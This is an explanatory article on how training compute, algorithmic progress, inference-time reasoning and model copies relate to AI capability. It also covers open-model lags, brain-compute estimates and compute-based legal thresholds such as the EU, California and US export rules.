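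A shortage of chips also gives companies a reason to find better methods. Z.ai's recently released GLM-5.4 has 750 billion weights, and the company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion.

### A fixed step for every tenfold increase

GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. Epoch AI plotted models' scores against their estimated training compute and found that most models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations did little better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports a rise of about 17 points for the same increase in compute, although the scores are more scattered.

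A relation of this kind is logarithmic:

expected gain in points = 12 × log10(compute ratio)

The logarithm is the number of tenfold steps in a ratio, so it is 1 for a ratio of 10, 2 for 100 and about 0.3 for 2. The calculation below applies the formula to two sets of hardware.

1. Find the ratio of their speeds. Colossus 2, at Epoch AI's latest estimate of 1.475 million H100-equivalents, is 14.75 times as fast as a cluster of 100,000 H100s.
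2. Assume that both train for the same time at the same utilisation. The ratio of training compute is then also 14.75.
3. Take the logarithm, which is 1.17.
4. Multiply by 12. The larger site would gain about 14 points, so if the smaller one produced a model that scored 50%, the larger one would produce a model that scored about 64%.

Doubling the hardware would add only 3.6 points. The table checks the formula against models whose compute and scores Epoch AI lists.

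| Models compared | Compute ratio | Predicted gain, points | Actual gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B | 9.8 | 12 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.1 405B | 4.8 | 8 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 to Llama 3.1 405B | 38 | 19 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V2 to GPT-4 | 21 | 16 | −9 |

The formula works well for Meta's Llama models but badly across models from different companies. GPT-4 scored 33% and DeepSeek-V2 scored 42%, although OpenAI had used far more compute. Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-4's compute rough, but even the low end of its range is eight times DeepSeek-V2's. DeepSeek-V2 came out 11 months after the version of GPT-4 in the test, and its developers had better methods by then.

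The line can't continue for ever, because no model can score more than 100%. Epoch AI fits S-shaped curves to benchmark results, and these flatten as scores approach the top. Nobody outside the companies that build the leading models of 2026 can check whether the 12-point figure still holds for them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that compute figures are scarce for closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service.

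Even an accurate test score can't show that one AI system is "twice as capable" as another. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the problem to temperature. Two degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one degree, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. A test score similarly depends on which questions the testers chose.

When Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, it scored at least 59 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). It scored 48 on a later version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 vs Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5*, and it scores 37 on the current version. The model stayed the same, but the company replaced some of the tests with harder ones.

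### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It comes from better model designs, training data and training techniques. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives a much higher one. The last column shows how long a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would take to catch up at each rate, if the leader's model stayed the same.

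| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What it covers | Time to offset a tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | about 3 times | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2025) | about 4 times | a personal guess | 1.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *Price of Progress* (2025) | about 3 times | prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 2.1 years |
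| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | all training, 2023–2025 | 7 to 10 months |

MIRI's figure is higher partly because it includes post-training. It is also based on the models that reached a given level with the least compute, usually after other models had already reached it. Later developers need less compute because they can copy published methods and train on the leading models' answers. The lower figures are a better guide to how fast the leading companies improve, and MIRI's is a better guide to how long they keep their lead.

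These numbers are all uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that pre-training improves several-fold each year but advises against trusting the specific estimates.

Better methods also help most when a developer already has a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with results from small experiments. For models trained with about 10^16 operations, better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the gains measured at 2023 levels of compute. A university with a few chips therefore can't assume it benefits as much as a company with a large data centre.

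Some writers multiply the two kinds of progress to get "effective compute", the raw compute a developer would have needed without better methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used about 10,000 times as many operations for GPT-4 as for GPT-2. It estimates that better pre-training methods added another factor of 80, and that post-training brings the total to about ten million. Multiplying them assumes that the gains from better methods don't depend on the amount of compute, which the small experiments contradict.

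### How quickly smaller and open models catch up

A data centre can do arithmetic hundreds of thousands of times faster than a gaming PC. Yet Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models (those with weights anyone can download) small enough to run on one consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. The card only has to run the model, which someone else trained on a large cluster. Comparing the card's speed with the data centre's leaves out the computing used for that training.

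Open models in general are closer behind. HeadTopics' Japanese report *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes a December 2026 comparison by the engineer Sebastian Raschka. He used one version of an Artificial Analysis index, so that changes to the tests would not distort the trend, and found when a closed model had first matched each open one. On December 3 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier.

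The lag depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it came out, and the gap then grew by a day every day. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, Kimi K3 95, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Amazon's Ergo 175.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* covers January to May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, based its estimate on the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can train for public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to what users notice.

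A model that anyone can download may still be too large for most people to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for it uses at least 64 AI chips. On Mozilla's chart in September, the best open model that fits on one server was about 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one GPU was 23 points below. People with limited hardware can therefore still run only less capable models, even though newer models keep raising what a given chip can do.

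### Muse Ember and the cost of a task

Two of Meta's current models differ greatly in cost but only slightly in score. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* gives these figures for its index. The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder (max) | 44 | $6.95 | 18.0 minutes |
| Muse Wonder (high) | 41 | $4.56 | 12.9 minutes |
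| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 37 | $2.39 | 15.1 minutes |
| Muse Ember (max) | 36 | $0.14 | 4.2 minutes |

Muse Ember scored 8 points lower than Muse Wonder at a fiftieth of the cost. If cost were proportional to compute, fifty times the compute would have added 8 points, or a little under 5 for each tenfold increase.

Cost is only a rough measure of compute, however. Meta sets the price of each token and can include a large profit or accept a loss to win customers. The price also depends on how many users share a chip and how much of the prompt the system has already stored. Muse Spark costs 17 times as much per task as Ember, but its average price per token is only about 11 times as high, so Spark must use more tokens, or a more expensive mix of them, for each task.

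The cost per task also excludes part of the compute used to develop Ember. According to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026), Meta trained Ember with help from its largest model, Muse Wonder Full. Without that model, Ember would probably have scored lower or cost more to develop.

The 8 points may also matter more to some users than to others, since Ember's lower price doesn't help anyone whose task only Muse Wonder can do. Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 both score 36 overall, but on FrontierCode, a test of real engineering work, Haiku scores 34.9% and Ember 27.2%. Meta presents Ember as a model for routine, repetitive work and Wonder as the one for planning.

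### Training, post-training, thinking and copies

A company can spend the same chips in four ways, and extra compute brings a different kind of return from each.

| Use of compute | What more of it buys |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | a roughly fixed step in ability for each tenfold increase |
| Post-training | better performance on chosen kinds of task |
| Thinking at the time of use | better answers, at a higher cost for every answer |
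| Running more copies | more work done at once, roughly in proportion to the hardware |

Post-training can improve a model without much more compute. Epoch AI lists the same training compute for Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, but they scored 38% and 45% on GPQA Diamond. The scores vary by a few points between runs, so chance may explain part of the gap.

Since 2024, developers have also let models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each extra token takes a full pass through the model, so using more computing power to answer can now rival training as a way to improve results. Muse Wonder gains 3 points at its highest setting for about 1.5 times the cost. Muse Spark 1.3's higher setting used 28% more reasoning on a banking test and raised the score from 47% to 52%. On a test of office work, it used 62% more and raised the model's Elo rating, a score from head-to-head comparisons,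 from 1,709 to 1,754. Under the usual Elo formula, the higher setting would win about 56% of comparisons with the lower one.

Running copies of a model is the one use of computing power where output grows almost in proportion to hardware. A company with ten times the chips can serve ten times as many users with the same model, if memory and network speed grow as well. If the model thinks longer and writes ten times as many tokens per answer, the same chips can produce only a tenth as many answers.

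Capacity to run models has recently grown faster than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while the total 8-bit speed of AI chips grew 2.6 times. A count of H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in capacity.

More copies of a model can also solve harder problems if they all attempt the same one. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts and a computer can check each answer, as it can with many programs and formal proofs. The probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. In practice the copies tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller, and it may disappear for work that is hard to check.

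### Comparisons with the human brain

Popular articles sometimes rate a chip as a fraction of a brain. The usual source is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith used four methods and judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. The report puts the chance that it would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

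| Method | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | signals between brain cells, and the operations needed to imitate each one | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Functional | operations a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, scaled up to the whole | depends heavily on the part chosen |
| Limit | the most bits the brain could erase per second with the energy it uses | an upper limit of about 7 × 10^21 |
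| Communication | how fast the brain moves information, compared with computers | the least developed method |

The mechanistic range comes from multiplying three uncertain numbers. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between its cells. Each passes on roughly 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and imitating one signal might take 1 to 100 operations. The limit method starts from the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts. The minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature, and dividing 20 watts by this gives the figure in the table.

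One H100 does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it reached Carlsmith's central figure when Nvidia launched it in 2022. That did not make it as capable as a person, because the figure is an estimate of how much computing power would be enough with the right software, which nobody had written. The figure also covers only arithmetic, not memory. If each synapse stored one byte, the brain would hold 100 to 1,000 terabytes, over a thousand times the H100's 80 gigabytes.

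The figure also doesn't set a limit on what slower machines can do. When an H100 generates a reply with a 70-billion-weight model for one user, memory limits it to about 6.7 × 10^12 operations a second. That is below the mechanistic range, yet the chip produces text faster than any person can type.

Training compute is also a poor guide to whether an AI system can match a person's abilities. A human brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 operations in thirty years. Meta used more than six times that to train Llama 3 70B, which could not do most people's jobs. Testing an AI system on a person's work is a better way to find out whether it can do that work.

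### Legal thresholds based on training compute

Several governments have used training compute to identify powerful models before anyone can test them. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since August 2025, the EU has placed extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

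In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss dangerous models. Epoch AI's GPQA data supports part of this argument. GPT-4 and Mistral Large, which are above the EU's threshold by rough estimates of their compute, scored 33% and 34%, while DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B, which are below it, scored 42% and 45%. GPQA is a science test and doesn't measure danger, but if the threshold misorders models on general ability, it probably misorders them on risk too. Hooker suggested changing thresholds over time and combining compute with other measures.

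Heim and Koessler defended the approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but point out that it rises with capability on average, that developers can calculate it before training starts, and that outsiders can verify it. They recommend using it as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely, then using tests to decide what safeguards a model needs.

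The two positions are closer than they look, because Hooker's evidence is mainly against treating the threshold as a measure of risk, and Heim and Koessler don't use it that way. They still disagree about how much a filter can miss before it stops being useful. Flagging a harmless model means some paperwork and testing for its developer, while a dangerous model that the filter misses may go unexamined.

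Algorithmic progress will make such misses more common. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that took 10^25 operations in 2025 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2028. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring has to cover more and more compute over time, or start out very broad. But lowering the line each year would bring in many small developers whose models are far behind the leaders. Even a fixed line would cover more models every year, because compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year.

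A newer difficulty is that thresholds on training compute don't count the thinking a model does when it is used. Muse Spark 1.3 has the same training compute at both of its settings, although one performs better. Distillation is another difficulty, because a developer can use a large model's answers to train a small one with little compute. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines partly address this by counting the compute a developer uses to generate training data.

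The newer laws account for some of these errors. The European Commission can classify a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing a systemic risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't pose one. California requires a state agency to review its definitions every year. Both provisions fit Heim and Koessler's idea of a filter, and the annual review also partly follows Hooker's proposal for thresholds that change over time.

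The US export rule of November 2026 limits speed instead of total operations. One data centre can offer Chinese companies up to 758 H100s without a licence. At 35% utilisation, these would need about 15 months to reach 10^25 operations and 12 years to reach 10^26. A company could halve those times by halving the compute its model needed, and could also train much faster by renting from several data centres, each just under the limit.
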